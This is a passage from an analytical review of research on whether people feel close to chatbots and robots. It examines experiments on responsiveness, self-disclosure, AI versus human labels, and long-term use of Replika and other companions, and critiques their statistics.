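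The researchers randomly assigned the depth of the questions, so *a* is a causal estimate. The other two coefficients are not causal estimates, because the researchers did not randomly assign how much users disclosed or how understood they felt. *Are Manipulation Checks Necessary?* explains that the link between a measured mediator and the outcome is only a correlation, even in a randomized experiment. To show that it is causal, researchers need another manipulation that targets the mediator.

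Other explanations fit the same correlations. Users who like the chatbot from the start may read its later replies more generously, in which case closeness increases perceived responsiveness. People who readily treat machines as people may disclose more, feel more cared for and feel closer, without any of these causing the others. The two ratings may also partly measure the same thing, since saying that a chatbot cared about you is much like saying that you feel close to it.

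Researchers can't easily use statistics to choose between these explanations. Rohrer, Hünermund, Arslan and colleagues (2022), in *That's a Lot to Process! Pitfalls of Popular Path Models*, warn that reversing the arrows in a model, or checking which version fits the data better, cannot identify the right one. *Uncovering psychological mechanisms mediating the effects of drugs* describes the same problem in research on psychedelics. Some studies conclude that the drugs relieve depression by making people psychologically more flexible, but when researchers measure depression and flexibility at the same time, the relief might equally have produced the flexibility.

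The best evidence in Telari's experiments is therefore the simple comparison between styles, which the researchers did assign at random. It shows that something about the warm style makes people feel closer. The stronger claim in the paper's subtitle, that perceived responsiveness "drives" the connection, is plausible but depends on the correlational links.

### Responsive robots before language models

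Psychologists had tested a machine's responsiveness a decade earlier, with much simpler equipment. Birnbaum, Mizrahi and colleagues (2016), in *What robots can teach us about intimacy*, asked 102 students in Israel to tell a robot about something that was troubling them. Harry Reis, who helped develop the interpersonal process model, was one of the researchers. The robot, Travis, was 28 centimetres tall and had no face. Students told their stories in three parts, and after each part Travis displayed one line of text on a tablet.

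For half of the students, Travis nodded as they spoke and then displayed a supportive line, such as "You must have gone through a very difficult time". For the others, it didn't nod and only asked them to continue. A hidden operator chose from a bank of preset phrases and sometimes adjusted them to fit the story, but the students believed that artificial intelligence was interpreting their words.

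These few cues had a very large effect on perceived responsiveness, which averaged 3.23 out of five for the supportive robot and 1.89 for the other (d = 1.79). They had a much smaller effect on how much students wanted Travis to keep them company when alone or at stressful times, such as a dental appointment (d = 0.41). Students' desire for company averaged only 2.20 out of five even with the supportive robot. The researchers didn't use a closeness scale, and wanting the robot's company is only a rough substitute for one.

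Students did not reveal significantly more to the supportive robot (d = 0.19). How much they revealed was also almost unrelated to how responsive they found it (r = .13), although Telari's chain depends on that link. The robot's preset phrases may explain why. Unlike a language model, which can tailor its replies to what it is told, Travis gave much the same reply to a student who described a serious illness and one who complained about a grade, so revealing more brought no extra support.

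The published figures also show how a mediation analysis could mislead. Among students who met the same version of Travis, the correlation between perceived responsiveness and wanting its company works out at about .41. If that correlation were entirely causal, and responsiveness were the only route, making Travis more responsive should have increased the wish for company by

0.41 × 1.79 ≈ 0.73 standard deviations.

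The actual increase was 0.41. The correlation may therefore be partly due to something else, such as some students liking robots and rating Travis highly on everything. The sample is too small to be sure, because the 95% confidence interval for the actual increase runs from 0.02 to 0.80.

In a second experiment, 74 single students told Travis about a good dating experience and then recorded a two-minute introduction for potential partners. Those who had talked to the supportive robot thought they came across as more attractive partners (d = 0.59). A responsive robot can apparently boost people's confidence for a while, but this doesn't show that they felt close to it.

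How responsive a robot seems also depends on its body. In *Machines as a Source of Consolation*, which appears to report on the same 102 students, Birnbaum, Mizrahi and colleagues describe a failed pilot with 26 people. Travis signalled a lack of interest as it had in an earlier study, by looking away and making dismissive comments, but participants found this version just as responsive as the supportive one. The researchers suspected that Travis's prominent ears made turning its head away look like "lending an ear".

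### A robot with active listening

Tran, Cha and Jeong (2025), in *A Robot That Listens*, came closer to isolating the effect of listening. Their robot asked people nine of the Fast Friends questions aloud, including "What is your most terrible memory?", and never answered any itself. The analysis covers 60 adults in three groups of 20.

In one group, the robot just asked the next question after each answer. In another, it also gave short listener signals while people were talking, such as "uh-huh", "oh wow!" or "oh no...", chosen to suit the mood of the answer. In the third, it gave the same signals and then responded to each answer with a few sentences from GPT-4o, which was instructed to paraphrase, reflect the person's feelings back, validate them and avoid judging. If the woman had told this robot about her promotion, it might have said that she sounded ashamed and worn out from keeping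 it to herself.

| Measure | Questions only | Listener signals | Signals and active listening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of utterances (median) | 249 | 499.5 | 625.5 |
| Depth of feelings disclosed (1–3, median) | 1.44 | 1.62 | 1.76 |
| Robot seemed to pay attention (1–4, mean) | 2.45 | 2.60 | 3.40 |
| Perceived empathy (median) | 45.6 | 45.8 | 52.8 |
| Closeness on the IOS scale (1–7, median) | 2 | 2 | 2 |

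People said about two and a half times as much to the active-listening robot as to the one that only asked questions. The evidence that they also disclosed more deeply is weaker. The standard tests showed no significant differences in depth. Tests for a steady increase in depth across the three groups were significant for information (p = .049) and feelings (p = .046), but not for thoughts. With three measures of depth, neither result would remain significant after a normal correction for multiple tests.

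Active listening made the robot seem more attentive than questions alone did (d = about 1.3). But it did not make people feel closer to the robot on the IOS scale or on two other closeness questions. The increase in perceived empathy was not significant either.

With 20 people per group, the experiment would detect a medium effect of d = 0.5 only about one time in three. It could easily have missed an effect as large as the one Telari's warm chatbot probably had. Still, the closeness ratings show no sign of a difference.

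### Opening up without feeling close

One reason people might tell a good listener more without feeling closer is that many listening behaviours, such as saying "uh-huh", are simply cues to keep talking, and people can respond to them without concluding that the listener cares. In the group that heard only short signals, the median number of utterances was double that of the control group, though the difference just missed significance (p = .064). Yet these people didn't feel significantly more listened to. Tran and colleagues also cite an experiment in which Alexa devices gave listener signals at nearly random moments, and people still disclosed more and felt more emotionally supported.

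Attention is also only part of what Reis and Shaver meant by responsiveness, which includes understanding, validation and caring. Tran's listening item measured how attentive the robot seemed, which is closest to understanding. If the robot seemed attentive but no more caring, the model wouldn't predict much closeness. The experiment therefore doesn't refute the model, but it does show that designers can't assume a chatbot that draws people out also makes them feel cared for.

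Tran and colleagues suggest that nine questions didn't give closeness enough time to develop. This is reasonable, since users who played Fast Friends with Hong and colleagues' chatbot started out nearly as distant and felt closer as the questions went on. Schneeberger and colleagues also found that 72 people felt closer to a virtual agent as they went through all 36 questions with it. In both studies, however, the machine answered the questions too, so it disclosed more in a longer session. A short session also can't be the whole explanation, because Telari's warm chatbot made a difference in only eight minutes.

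The IOS closeness scale may have hidden a small effect, because people tend to avoid its lowest option. Someone who felt no connection to the robot might therefore have chosen the same circles as someone who felt a slight one. But people could still have chosen a 3 or 4 if active listening had made a large difference.

The robot's body and voice may also have mattered. One person who heard only the listener signals called its comments "awkward", and another participant noticed pauses. A text chatbot can't mistime a spoken "oh wow!" Birnbaum and colleagues had Travis display its words on a screen because they worried that a robotic voice would put people off. But pairs of people felt closer in person than by text, so a body isn't always a disadvantage. Comparing Telari's and Tran's experiments can't show whether a body helps or hurts, because they also differ in many other ways.

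I think a more likely reason for the difference is that Tran's robot couldn't follow up on what people said. The model was instructed not to ask questions, so after each sympathetic paraphrase the robot went on to the next item on its list. Someone who had just described her most terrible memory would hear a kind summary of it, then a question about her greatest accomplishment. In conversations between people, follow-up questions were the only kind that predicted liking, and Telari's chatbot could presumably ask them in its free chats.

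However, Telari's warm chatbot may also have talked about itself, and there is some evidence against the view that listening alone explains closeness. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, link an AI's advantage in creating closeness to its greater self-disclosure. To separate the two explanations, researchers could let Tran's robot ask its own follow-up questions while still forbidding it to say anything about itself. If people then felt closer to it, the robot's self-disclosure could not be the reason.

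## Experiments that vary whether the partner is called a person or an AI

Kleinert and colleagues credit the AI's advantage to self-disclosure, but the AI's disclosures were invented. It played a student and told participants about a first love or a climb up Kilimanjaro. About half of the people who read its personal answers believed a person had written them, while the others knew or believed they were talking to an AI. By keeping the words the same and changing only the label, researchers can test whether a personal disclosure or a sympathetic reply still has an effect when people think it comes from a machine.

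In spring 2024, 492 students in Germany did a 15-minute text version of the Fast Friends procedure. They first answered three warm-up questions about their name, home and studies. Some then answered eight small-talk questions, such as what their favourite season was, while others answered eight personal ones, such as when they had last cried. After each answer, they read their partner's answer to the same question. They rated their closeness after the warm-up and again at the end, on a version of the IOS scale with nine pairs of circles.

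Participants had no live partner. Six students had written the human answers earlier in a laboratory. For the AI answers, the researchers asked Google's PaLM 2 to make up six typical students and answer as them. Random pauses made the exchange seem live, and the researchers excluded only six people from the first study for doubting that it was.

Because the partners' answers were prepared in advance, they never responded to what a participant wrote. If the woman had described her lost promotion, her partner would have gone on to its own proudest achievement without mentioning the promotion. Tran and colleagues tested the reverse case, a robot that listened but revealed nothing about itself.

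### AI answers against human answers

In the first study, all 322 participants thought their partner was human. After the personal questions, those who had read the AI's answers rated their closeness at 4.48 on average, compared with 3.85 for those who had read real students' answers (d ≈ 0.36). After small talk, closeness was higher with the human answers (4.33 versus 3.82), but that difference was not significant.

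The table includes the second study, in which some participants were told their partner was an AI. Kleinert and colleagues compared only the final ratings, as they had planned in advance, but they also report how much closeness increased, so I could estimate each group's starting score from the published averages. The final scores in the last two rows are also my estimates from those averages.

| Who wrote the answers | What participants heard | Questions | Closeness after warm-up | Increase | Closeness at the end |
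|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Partner is human | Personal | 3.15 | 1.33 | 4.48 |
| Human | Partner is human | Personal | 2.78 | 1.07 | 3.85 |
| AI | Partner is human | Small talk | 2.83 | 0.99 | 3.82 |
| Human | Partner is human | Small talk | 3.20 | 1.13 | 4.33 |
| AI | Partner is an AI | Personal | 2.7 | 1.02 | 3.7 |
| Human | Partner is an AI | Personal | 2.7 | 1.03 | 3.7 |

The people who were about to read the AI's personal answers already felt 0.37 points closer to their partner than the people who were about to read human ones, which is more than half of the final difference of 0.63. This early difference can only be chance, because the warm-up answers came from the same AI characters in every group. Closeness then rose by just 0.26 points more in the AI group, with a standard error of about 0.19, so that difference could easily be chance too.

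The researchers avoided subtracting the first rating because it already reflects people's first impressions and, in the second study, their reaction to the label. This is a good reason when comparing labels but a poor one when comparing AI and human answers in the first study, where everyone had the same label and the same kind of first impression. When Kleinert and colleagues compared the increases in ratings, combining small talk and personal questions, they found practically no difference between AI and human partners.

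So the claim that AI "outperforms" humans needs replication. It is safer to conclude that people who believed they were talking to a person became about as close to a made-up student as to a real one.

### Twelve scripts and a word count

To explain the AI's advantage, Kleinert and colleagues used software that counts words about the self, emotions and social life. The AI's personal answers scored 38.0 for self-disclosure and the human ones 32.3. This comparison rests on six scripts of each kind, and counting words does not measure how much an answer reveals.

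Kleinert and colleagues published all the scripts, translated from German, in a supplement, so readers can judge the depth of disclosure. When asked what she was most grateful for, one real student began, "My family and the experiences I've had so far." The AI in the same role began, "I'm most grateful for my family and friends." The AI tends to repeat the question's wording in its answer, which adds words like "I" and "my" without revealing anything more.

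Several of the human answers seem deeper than the AI's. Asked for his most valuable memory, one student described visiting his dying grandfather, while the AI in his role described reaching the top of Kilimanjaro. Another student wished her parents had gone to therapy before having children, whereas her AI counterpart wished she had spent more time in nature. But the AI revealed more when asked about crying. It always gave a reason, such as its character telling her mother about a breakup, while some students gave little more than a date.

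People felt closer to partners whose answers scored higher for self-disclosure (r = .24). But since the AI scripts generally scored higher, anything else that distinguished them, such as a more cheerful tone, would also have been correlated with closeness. Human ratings of depth and many more scripts would make it easier to test whether self-disclosure explains the closeness.

The researchers also suggest that the AI's openness led participants to open up, which then brought them closer. There is some evidence that openness encouraged disclosure, since participants disclosed slightly more to the AI than to the human partners (p = .049), and more to partners who disclosed more. There is little evidence that disclosing more brought participants closer. The paper's discussion says that participants' own disclosure was significantly related to their closeness, but the reported correlation was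 not significant (r = .12, p = .139).

### What the AI label changed

In the second study, another 170 students answered the personal questions after hearing that their partner was an AI. About half read the AI's answers and half read the human ones. Kleinert and colleagues compared them with the 164 students from the first study who had answered the same questions with a supposedly human partner.

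The AI label reduced average closeness from 4.17 to 3.72 (d of about 0.25). With an effect of that size, a random person who thought their partner was human would feel closer to their partner than a random person who thought it was an AI about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the label had no effect.

When people knew they were talking to an AI, closeness still rose by about a point after it described passing its school exams or crying over a sad book. Mutual vulnerability doesn't easily explain this, but the result doesn't show that the invented disclosures caused the increase. Closeness rose by about as much after small talk in the first study, and no group had a partner that revealed nothing. People may have felt closer simply because they had spent time answering questions together.

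More than half of the label's effect seems to have been there from the start. Participants who thought their partner was an AI felt about 0.27 points less close after the warm-up and 0.45 points less close at the end. The label may mainly make people feel more distant at first, and do less to stop them from warming to the partner later. The researchers did not test this, and chance may account for some of the early gap.

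The results don't establish the claim in the paper's title that AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human". On average, the AI's answers led by 0.63 points under the human label and by almost nothing under the AI label. But to show that the label made the difference, these two leads have to differ significantly from each other, and they did not (p = .155). They differ by about 0.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.2 to 1.4, so the AI label may have lowered the scores of the AI's answers much more than those of the human answers, or lowered both about equally.

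Kleinert and colleagues suspect that people put less effort into talking to an AI. Participants with a supposed AI partner wrote about 8% less, although what they wrote was just as personal by the word count, and people who wrote more felt closer (r = .26). Even if writing more directly caused closeness, the shorter answers would explain only a loss of about

0.25 × 0.26 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations,

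which is roughly a quarter of the label's effect. The rest must have another cause, such as doubt that an AI can mean what it says.

### When people played the chatbot

In an earlier experiment from 2018, Annabell Ho, Jeff Hancock and Adam Miner tested the effect of the label with a partner who could respond. Participants talked either about their feelings on something that worried them or about their schedule for the day. As Ho explains in Public Health Post's *Chatbot Chats to Improve Health*, every partner was human, but the researchers told some participants that they would be talking to a chatbot. They used human partners because chatbots could not yet respond well to emotional disclosures.

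In Ho's experiment, people who talked about their feelings felt better, more understood and warmer towards their partner than people who talked about their schedules. These benefits were the same whether they thought the partner was a person or a chatbot, and they disclosed equally in both cases. Ho attributes this to people treating computers as social actors.

This is encouraging evidence that attention can matter even when people think it comes from a machine. But *Replika in the Metaverse* reports a sample of only 98 people. A study of that size would have only about a one-in-four chance of detecting a label effect as large as the one Kleinert and colleagues found. The supposed chatbot was also a skilled human listener, so the result could not show whether the chatbots of the time listened well. Ho's dissertation from the same year (2018) reports that the partner's identity did affect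 some other outcomes, including disclosure behaviour and future well-being.

### Feeling heard

By 2024, language models could write the sympathetic replies themselves. In *AI can help people feel heard* (2024), Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak separately tested the effects of who wrote a reply and who people thought wrote it. They measured whether people felt heard, meaning understood, validated and valued, which is close to what Reis and Shaver meant by perceived responsiveness.

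Yin and colleagues found that AI-written messages made people feel more heard than human-written ones, but that people felt less heard when they thought a message came from an AI. The two effects seem to have been about equally large. According to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, people felt equally heard by the AI and by humans when the labels were accurate. Someone comparing a chatbot with a friend would then see no difference, because the AI label would offset the benefit of the chatbot's messages.

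*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* found a similar effect on perceived empathy. People rated medical advice as less empathic when they thought it came from an AI rather than a human (d = 0.27). They rated advice attributed to a human working with an AI as no more empathic than advice attributed to an AI alone.

*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* describes another experiment in which AI wrote every reply. People found the replies more empathetic when they were labeled as written by a human. But the more they suspected that the human had used AI to edit a reply, the less empathetic they found it. So the woman might find a friend's beautifully worded message about her promotion less empathetic if she suspected that a chatbot had helped write it.

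Under the interpersonal process model, feeling less heard should make people feel less close. That would only partly explain the lower closeness in Kleinert's study, because the partners there never responded to anyone. The partner's label must also have affected something besides how people judged a response, such as how much they expected to have in common with the partner.

### A dating match

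Szczuka, Mühl and colleagues (2025), in *10 Questions to Fall in Love with ChatGPT*, seem to contradict this. They told people in Canada and Germany that a new algorithm would find them a partner. Participants answered ten personal questions from the Fast Friends procedure and then read their supposed match's answers. ChatGPT had written all of the match's answers, but the researchers told some participants that the match was human and others that it was an AI.

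The analysis of 307 people found no significant effect of the label on closeness or on interest in the match. The published version, *10 Questions to Fall in Love with A Chatbot* (2026), draws the same conclusion. But average closeness was 4.11 for the human match and 3.85 for the AI match, a difference in the same direction as in Kleinert's study. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.1 to 0.6 points, so it doesn't rule out an effect as large as Kleinert's.

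The statistical model also removed much of the effect that it was meant to test. Szczuka and colleagues adjusted for how much people liked the answers, but people rated the answers after they had seen the label. They liked the same kind of answers less when they thought an AI had written them, by 5.09 to 5.39. An extra point of liking went with about one extra point of closeness, so the adjustment takes away roughly

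(5.39 − 5.09) × 0.995 ≈ 0.30 points,

which is slightly more than the whole difference of 0.26. If the label makes people like the answers less, and they feel less close as a result, that is one way the label works. The adjusted result shows only that the label made no further difference among people who liked the answers equally.

A second problem is that the researchers removed 192 of their 543 recruits because these people misidentified what kind of match they had. The final analysis omits another 44 without explanation and covers 136 people with a human match and 171 with an AI match. If the groups started out about equal, the human group lost more people, perhaps because some of them could tell that a chatbot had written the answers. Those who remained in that group may have been easier to convince, so the two groups are no longer strictly comparable.

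The score of 3.85 for an AI dating profile after ten short answers is also slightly above the average Gächter and colleagues found for a good friend, so it would be a mistake to take these scores literally.

### When the AI label helps

Calling the partner an AI helped in *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (Raveendhran and Foulk, 2026), whereas in the studies described so far it either did harm or made no clear difference. The 600 participants imagined arriving late for work at a bookshop and listened to a recording of their supervisor being rude to them. They wrote about how it made them feel, then all heard the same supportive message, presented as coming from either a coworker or an AI.

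People who thought the message came from an AI worried less about being judged (d = 0.44). They also felt less anxious (d = 0.57) and less stressed (d = 0.37). The benefits were smaller in a second experiment with 1,099 people, and it made no difference whether the human was a coworker or a stranger on a support hotline.

In a pilot study, people rated humans' capacity to judge others negatively at 6.2 out of seven and AI's at 3.8. They rated humans' capacity for empathy at 6.4 and AI's at 2.7. Believing that a partner is an AI can therefore make its sympathy less valuable and its company less threatening.

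For the woman who was too ashamed to tell her husband about the promotion, the second effect may matter more. But these two experiments measured fear and distress, not closeness. A person can feel relieved after telling something to an AI without feeling close to it, just as she might after writing it in a diary. The researchers also ran both experiments in 2021, when few people had talked to a capable chatbot.

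A small experiment found the opposite effect on comfort. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes how 22 people talked to two identical chatbots, one introduced as "Chatbot D12" and the other as a human research assistant called Sam. They wrote more to Sam and found the conversation more comforting, but they rated D12 as slightly friendlier and expressed stronger emotions to it.

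The topics may explain why the AI label helped in one case but not the other. Sam asked about fairly neutral topics such as work and personal goals, so people had little reason to fear judgement. Raveendhran and Foulk's participants had just had a humiliating encounter. If this is right, an AI label should do the most harm in pleasant conversations and the least when people have something to be ashamed of. No one seems to have tested this directly, and the experiments differ in many other ways.

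Most of the 22 participants suspected that Sam was a chatbot, but the label still made a difference. This suggests that a label can change how people behave without changing what they believe. A human name and introduction may remind people to talk as they would to a person.

### How large the effect is

Small samples probably explain much of the apparent disagreement. Averaging the label's effect on closeness in Kleinert's study with the unadjusted difference in Szczuka's gives a d of about 0.2, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.05 to 0.36. This is a rough estimate from two different tasks, but it is similar to the penalty for medical advice. An experiment would need about 400 people in each group to detect an effect of 0.2 four times out of five. None of the experiments on closeness had nearly that many, including Hong and colleagues' second study, in which telling users that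 their partner was an AI made no significant difference.

People who know they are talking to an AI probably feel somewhat less close to it. It is less clear whether this is because they discount its disclosures, its attention, or the AI itself. The drop in feeling heard suggests that they discount its attention. The main evidence on whether they also discount its disclosures is the comparison between AI and human answers in Kleinert's study, which was too small to settle the question. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* describes the wider evidence on machines that disclose as mixed, and mentions a chatbot whose deep disclosures failed to create intimacy.

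A partner labeled as an AI may still describe itself as human. In Kleinert's study, the researchers told participants that their partner was an AI, but the partner then introduced itself as a 25-year-old student living in a shared flat. This contradiction may explain some of the lost closeness. A chatbot that said it was software and talked only about that might create more closeness because nothing it said would sound false, or less because it would have less to say.

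These experiments also assigned people to a partner, whereas users of companion chatbots choose one and know what it is. When given a choice, people tend to prefer human empathy even when they rate the AI's more highly (*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*). Those who choose a chatbot anyway are probably less bothered by the label than the average participant, or have fewer people to turn to. For them, the negative effect of knowing that the partner is an AI could be smaller than 0.2.

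## Closeness over weeks and months of real use

The experiments with AI labels lasted minutes, but people who use a companion chatbot may talk to it for months. Social penetration theory predicts that over such a period, closeness to a partner who reveals nothing will stall. Testing that requires repeated conversations with a chatbot that says nothing about itself, but in most long-term studies the chatbot does say something about itself.

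### Five days with an AI assistant

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) came closest to having both. For five days, 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes a day asking a language model for advice about their relationships. The model's instructions called it an AI assistant and gave it no name or life story, but they did not forbid remarks such as "I'd find that hard too". The model probably said very little about itself, but the researchers counted only the users' disclosures, so it may have made some of its own.

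The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three versions of the chatbot. The first kept no memory between sessions, the second received a summary of the person's earlier conversations, and the third received a summary of a long questionnaire they had filled in about their personality, work, hobbies and recent life events. After each session, people rated their closeness to the chatbot on the IOS scale.

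Closeness rose by about 0.15 points per session, whichever version people had. With the forgetful chatbot, the published averages imply a rise from about 3.9 out of seven after the first conversation to 4.5 after the fifth. Compared with how much people differed from one another, that is a d of roughly 0.35. (Akbulut and colleagues give a d of 0.19 per session, but they divide by the variation left over after accounting for each person's own level, so their figure isn't comparable with most others.)

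The starting level is hard to take literally because it is slightly above Gächter's average for a good friend. The change over the week is more informative because the same people used the same scale each day.

In this trial, a chatbot's memory of earlier conversations added only 0.03 points per session to how close users felt to it, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.03 to 0.09. Even the top of that interval amounts to only about a third of a point over the four sessions after the first. Smith and colleagues had named poor memory as one of the main obstacles to a close relationship with a chatbot, but for the first week at least, the user's own memory of the conversations seems to be enough.

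Memory may affect whether people see a chatbot as a friend or a tool more than it affects how close they feel to it. Akbulut and colleagues describe an earlier trial in which Kirk and colleagues (2025) separately varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its users and whether it had access to their previous chats. Relationship-seeking had some effect on attachment. Access to past chats didn't make the chatbot more appealing, but it made people more likely to see it as a friend rather than a tool.

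### Whether closeness stalled

The steady rise over five days is mild evidence against the idea that one-sided closeness stalls quickly. But Akbulut and colleagues had no comparison group whose chatbot talked about itself, so they can't say whether self-disclosure by the chatbot would have made closeness rise faster. They also fitted a straight line to the five sessions, which would hide any levelling off on the last two days.

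People also disclosed more as the week went on. They rated their conversations as more intimate, and software found more personal details in their messages. The topics may explain this, since everyone apparently got them in the same order and the later ones invited more personal answers. On the first day, people described what they wanted from a healthy relationship. On the fourth, they recalled a time when someone had hurt them, and on the fifth, they planned a difficult conversation they needed to have.

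The number of disclosures rose somewhat faster with the chatbot that remembered past conversations (p = .011, in an unplanned analysis). Yet the people who used it did not rate their conversations as more intimate than the others did and, as in other cases where people told a chatbot more, they felt no closer to it.

Only Lee's three-week experiment, described earlier, varied a chatbot's disclosures for long enough to show whether the gap between a disclosing and a non-disclosing bot widens. The gap widened, as social penetration theory predicts, but the non-disclosing bot also made no small talk. The gap between the deeply and the slightly disclosing bots, which both made small talk, grew only a little.

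### Three weeks with Replika or word games

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika, a real companion product, or play the *New York Times* word games, a non-social activity. Participants were asked to do this for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days, and 155 completed the study.

The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or the effects they reported on their relationships with other people. With fewer than 80 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a difference smaller than about d = 0.45. More importantly, Guingrich and Graziano did not ask participants how close they felt to Replika, and they asked them not to tell it anything sensitive or identifying. This was a sensible precaution, but it discouraged the kind of disclosure that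 is supposed to make people close.

What people did afterwards is better evidence of whether they had formed a bond. Four weeks after the study, 65 people from each group answered a follow-up survey.

| | Replika | Word games |
|---|---|---|
| Continued after the study | 14 of 65 (22%) | 40 of 65 (62%) |
| Still using it at the follow-up | 6 of 65 (9%) | 26 of 65 (40%) |

Continued use is a crude measure of attachment, since people can use something every day without being fond of it. Still, only about one person in five went back to Replika after three weeks of daily contact, which suggests that this much contact doesn't usually create a strong bond.

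A minority may have responded very differently from the average. People who wanted company or support at the start of the study tended to see Replika as more humanlike (ρ = .40), and those who saw it as more humanlike reported better effects on their social lives. Loneliness at the start did not predict how humanlike Replika seemed. These correlations are between people's own ratings, so some participants may just have been more enthusiastic about everything. Some attributed a degree of mind even to the word games.

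People can grow somewhat attached to general-purpose assistants too. Guingrich and Graziano summarize a five-week study by Chandra and colleagues (2025), who encouraged 89 people to talk to chatbots such as ChatGPT or Copilot about personal and emotional matters for ten minutes a day. Another 60 people used AI and the internet as they normally would. Attachment increased among the 89, but dependency did not.

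### When the novelty wears off

Mitsuku, an earlier scripted chatbot later renamed Kuki, did worse. In a 2021 study by Emmelyn Croes and Marjolijn Antheunis, 118 people had seven short conversations with it over three weeks. According to Guingrich and Graziano's summary, participants reported liking the chatbot less and disclosing less to it over time, and at the end they did not see it as a friend.

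Kuki revealed a good deal, yet the pattern looks like the stall that social penetration theory predicts for a partner who reveals nothing. *I Am in Your Computer While We Talk to Each Other* (2022) analyses 420 of these conversations, from 60 of the participants. Kuki's persona was an 18-year-old from Leeds. Its lines included "I am a robot girl", which is roughly true of the software, and "I live in Leeds", which is an invented disclosure.

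| Share of statements | Users | Kuki |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed something about the speaker | 25% | 23% |
| Disclosed something in response to the other | 16% | 9% |
| Asked a question | 21% | 28% |
| Asked a follow-up question | 4% | 8% |

Kuki talked about itself almost as often as its users did, but less intimately (an average of 1.20 against 1.63 on a three-point scale). The researchers conclude that Kuki did not reciprocate its users' disclosures and that this may hinder a relationship. The first claim is too strong, because Kuki disclosed something in response in about one statement in eleven. The comparison with users is also harder to interpret because the researchers counted answering a question as a form of reciprocity, and users had more questions to answer than Kuki did.

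Kuki's disclosures fell from 28% of its statements in the first conversation to 20% in the seventh. People's liking for it declined over the same three weeks, but there are other likely reasons. Kuki often gave replies that did not fit the conversation, and scripted chatbots like it tended to repeat themselves and usually could not refer back to earlier chats. Users who have to keep explaining the same thing may lose interest however much the chatbot discloses.

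The transcripts also complicate the finding that people disclosed less over time, because the share of statements that disclosed something did not change significantly among the 60 participants. People may have written less overall, or their disclosures may have come to feel less meaningful to them. Either way, how much people say they disclosed is a different measure from how much they actually disclosed.

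Kuki's questions seem to have drawn people out more than its disclosures did. Users disclosed more in conversations where Kuki asked more questions, but how much Kuki disclosed was not significantly linked to how much they reciprocated. This fits the human experiments in which people liked partners who got them to talk. But nobody randomized Kuki's questions, and a user who willingly answers one question may prompt Kuki to ask another.

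An early study of Replika found that people used the chatbot less as the novelty faded but did not feel less close to it. In *Connect With Me*, Christoforakos, Feicht and colleagues (2021) had 58 people use it for at least five minutes a day for two weeks in August 2020. Their average use fell from 18.5 minutes on the first day to 8.5 on the last, while their average closeness on the IOS scale rose from 1.82 to 2.31.

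That final score is almost exactly the average that Gächter and colleagues found for an acquaintance. The comparison of the first and last days covers only 24 people, so the true increase could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9 points. Most of the increase came in the first three days, after which closeness levelled off.

Each day, people rated how intensely they had talked to Replika, from small talk to their innermost thoughts, and the average stayed at about two out of five. In Altman and Taylor's terms, these users never got far past the orientation stage. Those who talked more intensely also felt more connected to Replika at the end (r = .59), but either could have led to the other.

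Given the plateau after three days, closeness to the AI assistant in the newer trial by Akbulut and colleagues might have levelled off in the second week. The trial's five sessions cover roughly the period in which Replika's users were also getting closer to it. Language models have improved greatly since 2020, so we can't assume that today's users lose interest as quickly as Kuki's did, but five days are too few to show that they don't.

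| Study | Partner and length | What the chatbot said about itself | Measure | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croes and Antheunis | Kuki, seven chats in three weeks | Frequent but shallow, partly invented | Social attraction | Fell |
| Christoforakos and colleagues | Replika, two weeks | Replika's usual persona | IOS scale | Rose by 0.49, then levelled off |
| Chandra and colleagues | General-purpose chatbots, five weeks | Varied by product | Attachment | Rose |
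| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika, three weeks | Replika's usual persona | Continued use, not closeness | 22% continued afterwards |
| Akbulut and colleagues | AI assistant, five days | No life story in its instructions | IOS scale | Rose by about 0.15 per session |

### People who already have a companion

In most of these trials, researchers recruited people and gave them a chatbot, but others have interviewed people who chose one. Marita Skjuve and colleagues followed 28 new Replika users for 12 weeks, interviewing them every four weeks and surveying them every two. The results were published in 2022 and 2023. According to Guingrich and Graziano's summary, relationships with Replika formed gradually, much as social penetration theory describes for people, and took about a week of regular contact to develop.

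Replika talked about itself in these relationships. One of the ten conversation themes in the surveys was getting to know the chatbot, which users could do only if it said something about itself, whether true or invented.

Brandtzaeg, Skjuve and Følstad also interviewed 19 people who had a friendship with Replika about how they understood friendship with an AI. Such interviews are good for learning what a bond means to the people who have one, but they can't show how common such bonds are because they exclude people without one.

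*Beyond Human Bonds* (Nikolajczyk, Maier and colleagues, 2026) reports the interviews that bear most directly on reciprocity. Twelve Replika users described relationships that went through stages similar to those of human relationships, with the users' own disclosures playing a key part in deepening intimacy. But the relationships were often asymmetrical, with users drawing emotional support from Replika and not expecting a mutual exchange. Users noticed problems with its memory, but these did little to hinder the relationship, which agrees with the small effect of memory in Akbulut's trial.

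Nikolajczyk and colleagues see this as a challenge to traditional theories of relationships, and it does challenge the idea that people need to believe in a mutual exchange. But people who don't expect an exchange may still be getting one. The woman who lost the promotion might say that she doesn't need her Replika to tell her about its day, even though it does so every evening and she enjoys it. The interviews don't show how she would feel about a version that never did.

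*She's Like a Person but Better* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) compared Replika with ChatGPT, which has less of a persona, through a survey of 204 people and 30 interviews with heavy users of either one. Users of both were drawn to humanlike qualities, including personalized responses and a feeling of emotional resonance. Since OpenAI doesn't sell ChatGPT as a character with a past, this suggests that a good deal of the attraction comes from how a chatbot responds. However, users can ask ChatGPT to play a character, and it may sometimes describe feelings unprompted, so its users haven't necessarily been talking to a chatbot that reveals nothing about itself.

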